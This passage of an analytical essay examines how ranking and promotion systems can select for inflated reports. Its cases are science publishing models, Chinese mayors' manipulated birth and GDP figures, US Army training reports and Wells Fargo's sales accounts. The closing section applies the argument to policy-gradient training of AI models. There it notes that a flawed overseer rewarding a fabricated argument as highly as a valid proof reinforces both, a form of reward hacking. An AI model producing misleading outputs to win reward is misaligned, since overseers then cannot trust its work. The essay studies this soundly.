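This recovery counts against the idea that competition for publications must make methods worse. It is compatible with the model, because Smaldino and McElreath predicted decline only while the incentives stayed the same, and according to Bogdan the incentives changed. Leading journals used to print weaker results than other journals, on average, and now print stronger ones. The improvement happened within a decade, which is short compared with an academic career, so much of it probably came from working researchers changing their methods rather than from a new generation replacing them.

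### Do careless researchers do better?

In *Power and Success* (2021), a post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack tested whether weak methods bring success. He compared the estimated statistical power of studies by 304 social and personality psychologists with each researcher's h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. If weak methods brought success, the correlation should be negative. It was 0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.18. His power estimates were rather unreliable, but a more reliable measure gave almost the same result.

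This is the most direct evidence against the model's account of psychology, because it concerns the covariance between a trait and success, which selection depends on. But the h-index measures citations, while success in the model means having successors. Researchers also need a fair number of published tests to appear in such a sample, so it probably leaves out people who worked carefully, published little and left the field. A better test would be to follow everyone who finished a doctorate in a given year and see whose students later had their own labs.

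Another objection is that scientists don't compete on the number of papers. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who liked the 2016 paper, argued on his blog that they compete for impact, and that almost anyone would prefer one paper in a top journal to five in lesser ones. Numbers do seem to matter in some places. Biologists newly hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino and McElreath agree that prestige counts, but reply that competing for it would also select for surprising results, which are more likely to be false. They also accept that many committees judge quality, which may be enough to maintain standards in some fields. How far the model applies therefore depends on the field and on how well its committees can recognise good work.

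### Do labs copy methods as the model assumes?

In the simulation, a new lab takes all its methods from one successful predecessor. Real researchers also learn from textbooks, colleagues and reviewers. If they learn a common standard from these sources, it works like the repair company's printed manual and weakens inheritance. Smaldino and McElreath argue that copying successful colleagues would only speed up the decline, which is true if the successful ones are careless. They give little evidence on inheritance. They cite research showing that a small number of elite universities, typically with very high publication rates, train most new faculty, but this doesn't show whether the new faculty keep their teachers' methods.

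The exact copying rule seems to matter less. Kohrt and colleagues cite a later model in which each lab's chance of being copied was proportional to its points, and the decline still occurred.

Stewart and Plotkin changed a different assumption, that labs draw hypotheses blindly. In their model, effort also helps a lab choose hypotheses that are likely to be true, for instance by developing theory. In simulations with 100 labs, effort collapsed when the share of true hypotheses was fixed at 1 per cent for every lab, and also when it was fixed at 25 per cent. But when labs could raise their share from 1 towards 25 per cent by working harder, effort rose and false positives stayed rare, without any replication. A lab that cut its effort slightly tested hypotheses that were less likely to be true, and because it still tested them fairly carefully, it published less.

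The careful state is stable only against small changes. A lab that dropped to minimum effort and used methods that confirm everything would publish more than any careful lab, and Stewart and Plotkin found that the careless state is always stable too. In these simulations, a single number sets how carefully a lab both chooses and tests its hypotheses. If a lab could choose carefully but test carelessly, selection would presumably favor careless testing again, as it did when every lab had good hypotheses without effort. As in the repair company, inflation is less likely to spread where the habits that cause it also lower the reported numbers.

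### Are findings simply true or false?

Gelman's other complaint was that real effects vary in size and are rarely exactly zero, so it makes little sense to sort findings into true and false. Smaldino and McElreath agreed in their replies, and Smaldino said they had used the division as a rhetorical device. The percentages in the table above therefore cannot be used as estimates for any real field. They also depend heavily on the share of hypotheses that are true, which nobody knows. In one of Schneck's calculations, 16 per cent of significant findings are false if half of all hypotheses are true, and 57 per cent if one in ten is.

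van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, asked instead how often a significant result has the right direction. They analysed about 180,000 studies in 16 collections, from medicine to political science, and adjusted for selective publication. In every collection, at least 96 per cent of significant results pointed the right way. Yet an exact repeat would reach significance again in the same direction only 58 to 78 per cent of the time, and no more than a third of the studies in any collection had the recommended power. They do not extend their optimism to studies that there is reason to distrust.

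If most effects are real but small, selection for weak methods would mainly produce exaggerated estimates. Suppose a true effect is as large as the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. To count as significant, the estimate must be at least 1.96 times the standard error. Any significant estimate is therefore at least about twice the true effect, even if its direction is right and the researcher reported it unaltered.

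## Do real promotion systems reward inflated numbers?

A researcher testing whether a real organisation promotes people for inflating their results needs to know what they reported, what they achieved and who was promoted. The achievements are usually unknown, because an overseer who could see them would not need the reports. Chinese local government is the best-measured case, since economists have found independent evidence of what happened in each city. Later censuses show how many births a city had in a given year, and satellites record how much light it gives off at night.

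### How provinces assess city leaders

Most of the evidence concerns prefecture-level cities, the tier of government just below the province. China has about 300 of them, typically with one to eight million people each. A mayor runs the city's daily business, while a Communist Party secretary has the same administrative rank but more political power. Provincial authorities appoint both. Yi's *Political Structure and Balance of Power* describes the usual career path, in which a mayor becomes a party secretary and may then rise to vice-provincial rank. China has only about 2,000 officials at vice-provincial rank, compared with about 10,000 at the rank that mayors and party secretaries hold.

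In 1993, a national policy in China required provinces to judge officials by their political integrity, competence, diligence and achievements. *Mayors’ Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (Zeng and Zhou, 2023) reports that achievements carried more than 60 per cent of the weight and generally meant growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the local economy produces. Birth control was another top priority under the One Child Policy.

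Local governments supplied these figures. *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (Ni and Jiang, 2024) explains that the statistics bureaus that calculate a city's GDP answer to the city government, which can adjust the numbers before they go to the capital. Between 1999 and 2016, growth averaged 11.7 per cent a year in the cities' figures, 11.1 per cent in the provinces' and 9.3 per cent in the national ones, although all three describe much the same economy.

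### Reported births and census births

*The Limits of Meritocracy*, a working paper by Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016, revised 2019), covers 697 mayors in 211 cities between 1985 and 2000. The researchers measured a mayor's performance by how far the city's rate of natural increase (births minus deaths per 1,000 people) fell below the target that the five-year plan set for the province. Workers in villages and neighbourhoods kept a card on every woman of childbearing age, and the city added up the births and sent the total to the province. The workers' pay and careers did not depend on the numbers, so the researchers think any manipulation most likely came from the mayor.

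To estimate the actual rates, they worked backwards from the 1990 and 2000 censuses, which provincial leaders could not have used when making their yearly decisions. The average target was 10.6 per 1,000, the average reported rate was 7.7 and the average census rate was 8.3. Underreporting of about 0.6 per 1,000 would amount to 3,000 unreported births a year in a city of five million. The province wanted lower rates, and officials pursued them by means that included mass sterilisation and coerced abortions.

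Among mayors who reported meeting the target, lowering the reported rate by another 1 per 1,000 was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of promotion that year, compared with an average chance of about 13 per cent. The researchers estimate that a 10 per cent increase in GDP would have helped a mayor about as much. Among mayors who reported missing the target, the size of the miss made no detectable difference. The census rate did not predict promotion either, with an estimated effect of −0.2 points and a standard error of 0.5.

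The evidence for the reward is only suggestive, since the 1.7 points are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Well-connected mayors might both report good figures and win promotion for other reasons, so the researchers used changes in the targets, which mayors did not control and which immediately made reported performance look better or worse. The estimate rose to 2.8 points but was no more precise.

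Suárez Serrato and colleagues conclude that the system in effect promoted mayors at random, as far as real birth control was concerned. This goes further than their main regression can support. The regression includes reported and census performance together, so the census estimate shows only whether real performance helped a mayor in addition to its effect on the report. Write r for reported performance, q for census performance and b for inflation, so that r = q + b as in the repair company. The estimated effect on the chance of promotion, in percentage points, is then

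1.7r − 0.2q = 1.7(q + b) − 0.2q = 1.5q + 1.7b

Preventing a birth in the city therefore helped the mayor almost as much as leaving one out of the report. We would expect this if the province relied on the report because it had no other information. Promotion would be close to random only if the reports contained very little information about the actual rates.

The reports may indeed have contained little information about real performance. Across mayors and years, the standard deviation was 3.7 for reported performance and 5.4 for census performance. If inflation were independent of outcomes, the reports would vary more than the outcomes. Perhaps mayors with poor results inflated most, which would have hidden real differences between cities. Or the census reconstruction may contain a lot of error, since people move and the census did not always record where they had come from.

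### What the audits changed

The central government checked birth reports through the census and occasional national fertility surveys. The 1992 survey found that reports had understated the birth rate by 18 per cent. Suárez Serrato and colleagues found that the gap between census and reported rates was 0.33 per 1,000 smaller in the years just before such checks than in other years, a reduction of roughly half.

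Most of this change came from a lower census rate, while the reported rate hardly moved. Mayors seem to have made their reports more accurate by enforcing the policy harder, rather than by admitting to more births. But the cities' GDP was also about 19 per cent above trend in those years. The researchers suggest that mayors who could cheat less on births worked harder on growth or inflated the growth figures more. It is hard to attribute such a large increase to an approaching survey, so the comparison may also reflect other ways those years were unusual.

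### Promoting at random and promoting the least honest

The paper also contains a model of how weak checks affect the quality of the people promoted. A provincial governor promotes one of several mayors, who differ in ability. Each mayor decides how hard to work and then what to report. An audit always exposes a large exaggeration but exposes a small one only with some probability, and the governor fires any mayor whose exaggeration the audit proves. If all the mayors exaggerate, the expected ability of the one who wins promotion is

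k × A + (1 − k) × ā

where A is the expected ability of the winner if the governor could verify every report, and ā is the average ability of all the mayors. The weight k depends on the strength of the audit and is zero when audits reveal nothing. For example, if the average ability is 50, perfect checking would produce a winner of 70 and k is one quarter, the expected ability of the promoted mayor is 55.

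In this model, inflated reports can at worst make promotion random. That result depends on the assumption that mayors differ only in ability. They are all equally scrupulous, so promotion cannot favour less scrupulous mayors. In one version of the model, the weakest mayors even report truthfully, because they would have to exaggerate so much to win that the audit would catch them.

Promoting no better than at random is therefore different from promoting the least honest. A lottery favours neither good outcomes nor inflation, while the repair company's ranking picked managers who were well above average in both. A ranking can also do worse than a lottery. If inflation varies twice as much as outcomes, and the correlation between the two is below −0.5, the managers with the best reports will on average have done worse work than the rest. The birth-control estimates do not suggest anything so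 extreme, because real results still raised a mayor's chances of promotion.

Provincial leaders apparently believed that they were promoting able mayors. Reported birth results mattered most for promotion in provinces where birth rates and migration fluctuated least, and a good figure was therefore better evidence of ability. Suárez Serrato and colleagues take this as a sign that leaders sincerely tried to find good mayors but overestimated how well their audits worked.

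### Growth figures and light at night

Researchers cannot check a city's reported economic growth against a later census, so they use satellite images of its lights at night. Light tends to increase with economic activity, and a mayor cannot edit the satellite record. *Career Incentives, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses night light to predict the growth of Chinese cities, and measures exaggeration as official growth minus predicted growth.

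Exaggeration increased during the first term of a city's top official and peaked in its last year. It also increased when political rivals performed well, especially rivals in cities with similar economies. Leaders who exaggerated more had a better chance of promotion. Leaders held back partly because high growth in one year raises the target for the next, and because they could blame their predecessors for poor figures. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* (Xu, Xu and Si, 2022), an earlier version of the same research, also found that rivals drove up one another's exaggeration and that good local institutions restrained it.

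The method could mislead about promotions because it counts any real growth that the lights miss as exaggeration. If a party secretary attracts software companies that produce a great deal but give off little light, the city will appear to have exaggerated. If the secretary then wins promotion for that growth, it will look like a reward for false figures.

Zeng and Zhou tested directly whether growth in light predicts promotion. In their data on mayors from 2003 to 2013, each extra percentage point of reported growth over the latest two years was associated with a 1.2 point higher chance of promotion. Growth in light had no detectable effect, but the estimate was −0.5 points with a standard error of 0.8, so the data cannot exclude a benefit from real growth almost as large as the benefit from reported growth.

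Light seems sensitive enough to reveal large changes in a city's economy. When stricter pollution rules took effect in 2005, official growth in the affected cities fell by 1.5 points and growth in light fell by 1.2. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, light fell in cities that relied on foreign investment, as one would expect.

### Does performance decide promotion at all?

Many scholars doubt that Chinese leaders win promotion through performance, whether real or reported. Pang, Keng and Zhang, in *Does Performance Competition Impact China’s Leadership Behaviour?*, list ten earlier tests of whether economic performance leads to promotion. Three found a significant effect, two found one only among county leaders, and five found none. Of the five that covered prefecture-level cities, four found no significant effect at that level.

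The economist Michael Wiebe is one of the sceptics. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he reports that he collected data on city leaders for his dissertation and found no evidence that growth led to promotion. When he repeated tests from published papers, many of his results differed from the originals, although Pang and colleagues point out that he did not have the original data. *Meritocracy or Patronage* examines officials one level higher, in the provinces, from 1978 to 2020. Having worked with central leaders improved their chances of promotion, but economic performance did not.

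Pang and colleagues also asked whether competition for promotion makes city leaders work harder. They measured effort by local government budgets and borrowing from 2000 to 2015 and found no significant effect. From their fieldwork, they report that officials can also get ahead through personal ties, displays of loyalty and bribes. Officials who can rely on these have less need for a high growth figure, whether accurate or inflated.

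If these scholars are right, the third step of the selection argument, that good reports bring promotion, is weak or absent for growth in Chinese cities. Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the birth-control study, which concerns a different target, but the effect it found is modest. A mayor who moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reported performance would have raised their yearly chance of promotion from about 13 to about 15 per cent. The repair company, which promotes strictly by rank, selects for inflation much more strongly.

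People may inflate their figures even when the rewards for doing so are weak. A mayor who believes that growth decides promotion has a reason to exaggerate, even if the belief is wrong. But selection depends on what the province actually rewards, so widespread exaggeration does not prove that the system selects for it.

### Separating selection from incentive response

As with the branch managers, a change in the same people over time is an incentive response. Suppose city leaders exaggerate growth by an average of one point in their first year and three points in their last, while those who win promotion exaggerate by an average of four points in their last year. The increase from one point to three is an incentive response. The one-point difference between the promoted leaders and the average for all leaders in their last year is a selection differential, so the system favoured exaggerators.

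The winners' earlier years would help show whether promotion favoured a lasting habit of exaggeration. If the winners already exaggerated by two points in their first year, when the average was one, they probably differ from their colleagues in some lasting way. If they started at one point like everybody else, they only responded more strongly as the decision approached. That tendency could also be lasting, but it would show up only when the next promotion came near.

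In these terms, the increase that Xu and colleagues found during the first term is a response to incentives, and the better promotion prospects of those who exaggerated are evidence of selection. Chen, Qiao and Zhu (2021), in *Chasing or cheating?*, found that county officials also responded to incentives. Officials early in their tenure, who could expect a better chance of promotion, manipulated GDP more than those later in theirs. The effect was smaller where superiors or local people held officials more strictly to account.

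The clearest evidence that officials respond to the chance of promotion comes from an age limit in China. Mayors who reach 58 can no longer rise to vice-provincial rank, and their chance of any promotion drops sharply. Zeng and Zhou found that before 2013, official growth was 3.4 percentage points higher under mayors just below the limit than under mayors just above it. Growth in night-time light differed by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and neither electricity use nor the number of new firms showed a clear difference. The gap in official growth was still 3.3 points when they compared the same mayors before and after they reached the limit, so it cannot be due to different kinds of mayors being on each side.

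After 2013, the central government told provinces to put less weight on growth, and the difference disappeared. Mayors aged 57 still had a 53 per cent chance of promotion, compared with 11 per cent at 58, so they had as much reason as before to want a good record but less reason to inflate growth figures.

The evidence of selection is less clear, partly because of how the studies compare mayors. The birth-control study's estimate of 1.7 points comes from comparing each mayor's better years with their other years. This removes differences in connections and talent, but it also removes any lasting difference in honesty. A simpler version, which also compares different mayors with each other, gives 1.1 points for reported performance and none for census performance. That version is more relevant to the selection argument, but unmeasured advantages can distort it more easily.

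Zeng and Zhou's result for growth also depends on comparing the same mayor at different times. A mayor's average reported growth over the whole term did not predict promotion, although this estimate is very imprecise. Their data therefore support the idea that a good recent figure helps a mayor get promoted, but they don't show that provinces tend to promote mayors who always report high growth.

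All the formal models treat misreporting as a choice. Mayors weigh a better chance of promotion against the risk of punishment, and Ni and Jiang let each official pick a level of falsification. That assumption is reasonable for the birth figures, because a document from Fujian province warned officials not to underreport or fake them and threatened to count violations against the officials in their annual evaluations. The studies can therefore support the claim that flattering reports lead to promotion, but they are not evidence that inflation spreads among people who mean to be honest. The next section explains how someone can report a false number without deciding to lie.

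### What promoted officials do next

For inflation to build up, promoted officials would have to keep inflating or teach others to do so. None of these studies follows them into their new posts and also measures the reports of the people they appoint. Ni and Jiang come closest, with data on the leaders of 287 cities. They estimated true growth from several indicators that local governments are unlikely to manipulate and counted the rest of official growth as falsification. Falsification declined as an official's career went on.

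This decline counts against the idea that promotion simply reinforces a habit of falsifying, but it does not rule out lasting differences between people. An official who falsified more than colleagues at 45 might still do so at 55, even if all of them falsified less by then. Ni and Jiang also found that younger leaders falsified less than older ones and produced more real growth. Leaders who run a city at a young age have usually risen fast, so if promotion strongly favoured inflation, we might expect them to inflate more. However, they may have inflated their figures in earlier posts, or risen through education or connections.

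Zeng and Zhou found that when an outgoing mayor was between 54 and 57, and so had a strong reason to inflate, the successor reported about 1.3 points less growth in the first year than other new mayors did. Growth in light showed no such drop. Successors seem to have removed some of the inflation from the figures, presumably because an already inflated GDP is hard to raise further and a new mayor is in no hurry to impress. Yi describes a related restraint on mayors, who often go on to become party secretary of the same city and would then have to deal with their own inflated figures.

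A successor who corrects the figures is evidence against exaggeration passing from one mayor to the next through the office, but officials could still pass it on to people they train or appoint. The province, not the outgoing mayor, chooses the successor. A better test would follow mayors who become party secretaries, as 45 per cent of those in the birth-control study did, and compare how much they exaggerated in each job. Party secretaries also have a say in choosing officials below them. Researchers could use Chen and colleagues' measure of exaggeration in counties to check whether it rises after an exaggerating secretary takes over the city above. They could also check whether the county leaders that secretary favoured still exaggerate once they work for somebody else.

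## How do people report false numbers without deciding to lie?

Promotion can spread inflated reporting only if some reports are already inflated. In the repair company, the inflated reports came from managers who believed that a running boiler was a finished job. Researchers in accounting, psychology and statistics have described other ways that people who mean to be honest can produce flattering figures. Investigators found some of these in the US Army and at the bank Wells Fargo, along with many reports that people knew were false.

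### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Head office wants working boilers but counts completed jobs because they are easy to count. A manager who hears about the count every week may come to treat it as the purpose of the branch. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) calls this surrogation, in which managers act as though a measure were the thing it represents. Such a manager asks only whether the job counts, not whether the customer has a safe boiler, and so reports 55 sincerely.

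In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more surrogation when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on several. They attribute this to a general tendency to answer an easy question in place of a hard one. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found less surrogation among managers who had chosen the strategy themselves, but deliberating about the strategy did not reduce it. This suggests a risk of surrogation at the repair company, where branch managers have no say in the strategy and trainees may learn how to count jobs before anyone explains why the company counts them.

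Surrogation is hard to distinguish from self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people online to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine treatments, all within the acceptable range, but the cheaper ones gave lower water quality. Half the participants received fixed pay and half received a share of the savings. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean larger savings, the average choice was 4.6 with fixed pay and 7.0 with the bonus. Akinyele counts this difference as surrogation, but people who earned more by choosing a cheap treatment may have known they were giving up water quality. Surrogation is the better explanation when people keep favouring a measure that no longer affects their pay, as managers in some experiments have done.

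### When honesty no longer seems to be at issue

*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes a form of self-deception in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision and act in their own interest while falsely believing that they have kept to their moral principles. The paper lists four things that make this easier, including euphemisms and the slippery slope. On a slippery slope, a branch manager might first count a job as finished when it lacks only the customer's signature, later one that lacks the safety check, and eventually one that lacks a part. Each job is only slightly less finished than the last, so the manager never faces a clear choice between an honest figure and a false one.

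A penalty can increase cheating. In *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe an experiment in which participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced no fine. The fine led them to see the choice as a financial decision rather than an ethical dilemma.

Ethical fading is less innocent than surrogation. A manager who has mistaken the count for the goal believes the figure of 55, but in ethical fading the manager may know that five boilers lack a part and not think of the figure as a question of honesty.

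### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

A researcher can get a false result from a correct calculation. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how this can happen even when the researcher set out the hypothesis in advance and ran only one analysis.

Suppose a researcher tests whether a training film makes engineers faster, and it has no effect. Her data cover five age groups. She notices that engineers in their thirties look faster after watching the film, thinks of a good reason why it would help them most, and tests only that group. If she had picked the group before seeing the data, her chance of a false positive would have been 5 per cent. But if another group had stood out, she would have tested that one instead, with an equally good reason. The chance that at least one of the five would pass the test is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. That is slightly higher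 than the false positive rate of a lab in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation whose effort has fallen from 75 to 15. Yet she has worked carefully and can truthfully report that she ran a single test.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Gelman (2016) points out that calculating it properly requires knowing which analyses the researcher would have run if the data had come out differently, and she may never have thought about that.

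Researchers can keep such habits because they know they are sincere. Brian Wansink was a food researcher whose university had found misconduct in his work. In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, Gelman (2018) worried that when critics concentrate on misdeeds, researchers with poor methods may conclude that their own work is fine because they have not cheated.

### Filtering on the way up

A figure can also become inflated when several people each raise it slightly. Suppose the branches finish 1,000 jobs in a month, and each of five layers of management rounds up the total it receives by 3 per cent, perhaps to allow for jobs the managers are sure the engineers will finish by Friday. Head office then receives a figure of 1,159, about 16 per cent too high, although no single increase looks like a lie.

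If every region inflated its figures equally, the ranking would not change. But in a region where each layer adds only 1 per cent, the final figure is 5 per cent too high. For the same work, the region where each layer adds 3 per cent appears to do 10 per cent better, and its director may be promoted after personally adding only 3 per cent.

Managers can filter what they report by leaving problems out, without changing any number. If each layer passes on four of every five problems it hears about, only 33 in 100 get through five layers. Head office will hear about the most serious ones if everybody drops the most trivial, but it may hear mainly about small ones if people drop whatever would embarrass them.

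Deadlines also distort reports. For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) heard about an Army brigade whose commander had to report on Fridays. His battalions reported to him on Thursdays, and their companies reported on Wednesdays, so the companies had to describe events that hadn't happened yet. They guessed as best they could, and everyone knew the reports were inaccurate.

### The US Army's training reports

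Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, began with the Army's mandatory training. A 2002 study at the college had found that the Army's requirements for company commanders added up to 297 days of training, to be fit into 256 available days. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing for deployment could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

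A company that used every available day for this training could therefore meet about 86 per cent of the requirement. But commanders could seldom report that they had fallen short. To find out what they did instead, Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, including captains and majors at Army bases, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

The discussions tended to begin with denials. "I have never given a false report," one captain said. After about 20 minutes, officers would start to mention "fudging", "massaging" or "checking the box". Many insisted that this was better described as setting priorities or accepting prudent risk. Some of what they described in these terms was plainly false. One captain recalled that a squad of nine would send its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another said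 his unit's quarterly training on sexual assault consisted of gathering the platoons around their radios and telling them not to touch girls.

The officers seem to have sincerely believed in their own integrity. In a survey of more than 20,000 members of the Army, 93 per cent said that its values, which include honour and integrity, were close to their own. Wong and Gerras use ethical fading to explain how such officers could still sign false reports. An officer may feel uneasy about the first false signature, but after many more, signing becomes a way of getting through the paperwork. Ticking a box on a form is also easier than telling a superior the same untruth face to face.

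*Lying to Ourselves* still calls this lying, and says that in their routine duties "U.S. Army officers lie". Its evidence supports the word. The soldier who took the course nine times could not have believed that nine people had taken it. One captain falsified a report on possible brain injuries, changing how far somebody had stood from a bomb, because he feared that the Army would evacuate a lieutenant his soldiers needed. He wanted to protect them, but he knew the distance was wrong. Officers like him could sincerely believe they were honest while knowing that the facts they reported were false.

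Some of the people who received the reports distrusted them. One staff officer at the Pentagon said, "Nobody believes the data," and another admitted sending in inaccurate figures in an earlier job. The Army still used such data to answer questions from Congress and the Department of Defense. Even staff who knew that the figures were generally too high could not have worked out from that which units had done the training.

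Competition also discouraged honest reports. One officer explained that a commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent would look like the only one in the Army who had failed. If every other commander reports 100 per cent, the Army cannot use the reports to choose among those commanders, but the one honest report still counts against the commander who made it. Because the reports hardly vary, selecting on them no longer increases the average exaggeration, but it can keep honest reporting from coming back.

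In 1970, researchers at the War College described inaccurate reporting as "rampant". It was still happening in 2015, when nearly all the officers of that time had retired. Officers may have learned it from their predecessors, as one captain did when he arrived as a new platoon leader and found his sergeant printing certificates for training. Or each generation may have started doing it independently, in response to impossible demands. Discussions of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show how common false reports were or whether the officers who sent them were promoted faster.

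### Wells Fargo's sales accounts

Wells Fargo gave its branches sales targets for accounts, cards and other products, and kept raising them until 2013, when it lowered them modestly. Some employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers didn't need or didn't know about. The most complete description is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors released after their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

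Senior managers received reports of how many products were sold, but they said they wanted customers to use those products. The bank had a rough measure of use called the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts where customers deposited more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. Many regional leaders complained that the targets were leading staff to sell "junk" accounts, and that these sales raised the next year's target. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, 800 of which customers want, and the bank then asks it to sell 10 per cent more. If demand stays the same, the branch must sell 300 unwanted products instead of 200.

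Many people at Wells Fargo knew what they were doing. The lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that ended with employees resigning or losing their jobs, and found that most of the dismissed employees had admitted misconduct. Some had moved a customer's money into a second account so that the customer would appear to be using that account. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. The records are not a representative sample of the staff, since they cover people the bank had caught and the lawyers deliberately looked at more managers, but they show that some employees chose to lie.

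Branch managers often spoke of pressure from their superiors but rarely said that anyone had told them to break the rules. An employee accused a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct in only nine of the 1,341 records. Staff who worked under branch managers, however, often said that their branch manager had directed it.

Witnesses told the lawyers that the bank regularly promoted people at all levels for their sales, though not in every region or for that reason alone. Bankers who sold a lot became managers while still inexperienced, and they equated success with sales. For example, Pam Conboy took over Arizona in 2007 and within two years raised it from last to first in the bank's regional sales rankings. Witnesses credited her with some good management as well as intense pressure. One of the managers under her complained that district managers taught branches to invent needs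 for extra accounts so they could sell a customer several on the same day. The head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, held Conboy up as a model. The bank invited her to present her methods at a leadership conference, sent regional leaders to study them, and had her travel to teach them elsewhere, but dismissed her in February 2017.

This is better evidence of inheritance than the Chinese promotion studies, because the investigators could trace specific habits from place to place. One branch manager on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that debit cards "came with" their accounts. In some branches, employees learned from managers or colleagues how to manipulate customer information. But the directors did not compare the sales practices of people who were promoted with those of people who weren't, so nobody can calculate a selection differential from their findings.

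Some of the misconduct was clearly a response to incentives. Reported allegations rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, as the targets became harder to meet. They then fell as the bank eased the targets and watched its staff more closely. This quick reversal is weaker evidence that the same people changed their behaviour than it would be in most organisations, because at least 30 per cent of Wells Fargo's retail staff left every year. If everyone had been equally likely to leave, only about a third of the employees would have remained after three years.

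### What the bank's leaders believed

In 2013, the bank's chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many people it was dismissing for sales violations. The bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of its retail staff each year, which he and other leaders took as proof that the vast majority behaved well. The executive in charge of sales targets called it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. The leaders overlooked that the figure included only people the bank had caught, and that the bank dismissed another 1 per cent every year.

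They may well have been sincere, and their language resembles the Army's. Managers called unwanted products "slippage" and considered them a normal part of retail. But in 2004 Tolstedt wrote to Stumpf that rewarding bankers only for daily sales, combined with products that encouraged the wrong sales, was "asking for trouble". She may later have lost sight of this danger through surrogation, or she may have known the risk and accepted it.

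Senior managers filtered information more deliberately than someone who rounds up by 3 per cent. A report to the board's risk committee left out the figures on dismissals because the retail bank's chief risk officer had challenged them. The board did not learn that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people until the bank settled with regulators in September 2016. The directors think that Tolstedt and her risk officer probably held back information to deal with the problem in their own way, not to encourage misconduct.

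The directors had their own reasons to tell the story this way. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls the investigation only nominally independent. An influential firm that advises shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it. It was useful to these directors to find that managers had withheld information from the board. The findings about who won promotion and how practices spread between branches did much less to excuse the board.

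### How much survives if some people lie?

Selection does not depend on motive. If head office sees only the report, a manager who sincerely overcounts by five jobs benefits as much as one who invents five. Finding plenty of lies therefore wouldn't refute the claim that misreporting can spread without them, but it would refute the claim that it usually does.

The formula for the selection differential can be used to calculate the size of this effect. In the repair company, outcomes had a standard deviation of 10 jobs and inflation one of 5, and the promoted managers' lead in inflation was 3.9 jobs. Suppose that inflation has two independent parts, a sincere one with a standard deviation of 4 and a knowing one with a standard deviation of 3. Their variances are 16 and 9, which add up to the same 25 as before. The promoted managers then lead by 1.755 × 16 / 11.2, or 2.5 jobs, in sincere inflation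 and by 1.4 jobs in knowing inflation. Selection raises both kinds, each in proportion to its variance. If the managers who count generously are also more willing to invent jobs, promotion selects for both kinds even more strongly.

Deliberate false reporting can also become unintentional, and vice versa. The first banker who told customers that a debit card came with the account probably knew this was false, but a trainee who heard it from a trusted manager might have believed it. A manager who counts stalled jobs in good faith starts misreporting deliberately if an auditor explains the rule and the manager ignores it.

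Motive matters more when an organisation investigates. People who lie knowingly may leave traces, such as a false telephone number or a transfer between accounts, and some confess. A sincere manager has nothing to hide or confess. If head office catches all the deliberate inflation and corrects it before ranking the managers, the promoted group's lead in inflation falls from 3.9 jobs to 2.6. The remaining lead is all sincere inflation, and is slightly larger than the 2.5 jobs that sincere inflation contributed before, because managers who count generously no longer have to compete with liars.

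## How does gradient descent reinforce a misleading report?

A training step doesn't depend on why an output scored well, just as a ranking of managers by their figures doesn't depend on why a figure is high. A short derivation shows this for the training step.

### The update rule

A model can respond to a task with many different outputs. Write π(y) for the probability of output y and r(y) for the reward it would get. The average reward is

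J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where Σ means a sum over all possible outputs. Developers want to raise J, so they need its gradient, written ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the reward for a given output, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can compute a sum over every possible output. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over outputs that the model actually produces:

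∇J = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

The training program can estimate this average from a sample. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the result, and subtracting the average reward r̄ makes the estimate less noisy. This gives the policy-gradient rule for one sampled output:

Δθ = η × (r(y) − r̄) × ∇log π(y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, Δθ for the change to them and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The last factor is the direction that makes y more likely. The parameters move in that direction if y scored above average and in the opposite direction if it scored below average.

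The overseer affects this rule only through the score r(y). When a flawed overseer gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, as in an example from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), the rule reinforces both.

Now split the reward in the same way as a manager's report:

r(y) = q(y) + b(y)

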